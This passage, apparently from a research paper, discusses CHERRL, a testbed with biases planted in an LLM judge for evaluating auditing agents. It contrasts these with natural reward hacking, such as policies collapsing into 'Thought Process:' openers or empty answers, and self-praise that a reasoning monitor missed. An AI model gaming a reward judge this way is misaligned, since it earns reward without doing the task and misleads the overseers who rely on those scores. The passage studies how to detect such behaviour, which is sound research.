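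CHERRL could also be used to test rescoring, because the size of the judge-specific gain is known. If 10% of a policy's answers have the planted feature at the start of training and 80% have it at the end, the bonus accounts for $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.35$ of the rise in reward. A held-out judge from another family should then show a transfer gap of about 0.35, and a much smaller gap would mean that this judge also rewards the planted feature. The calculation assumes that the ordinary judge is accurate. Two members of the team checked its scores at 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

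### From planted biases to natural ones

Planted biases are easier to find than natural ones in several respects. CHERRL's features are simple enough for a pattern-matching program to detect, each run has only one, and the agent's tools include checks for known kinds of shortcut. The bonus may also be visible in the rewards, because answers that are otherwise similar receive rewards that differ by a fixed amount. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a related concern about their own models, that narrow fine-tuning may change a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a behavior that emerges during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

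Some natural exploits are as crude as the planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that was susceptible to reasoning openers, where 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". An agent that can find "feel free to ask" would surely find that. But counting phrases would not reveal the rubric errors that Mahmoud and colleagues cataloged, such as answers that meet half of a two-part criterion, or the arithmetic mistakes that got past Wang's judges. To catch those, the agent would have to check the answers against the task, which the CHERRL runs never required.

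A detector's failure to find a planted bias is more informative than its success. A detector that misses repeated self-praise, as the reasoning monitor did on HealthBench, is unlikely to catch a policy that has learned to sound slightly more certain than it should.

Exploitation that arises without being planted can also provide test cases. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained on mathematics problems against a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly into empty answers. The problems have known answers, which can be used to check which runs went wrong. Giving an auditing agent all ten logs would measure its misses and false alarms under identical settings. If it raised no false alarms on the five runs that didn't collapse, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, so a useful estimate would need more seeds. Some of those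 five runs may also contain milder exploitation, which the anchor would have to rule out before they could count as clean.
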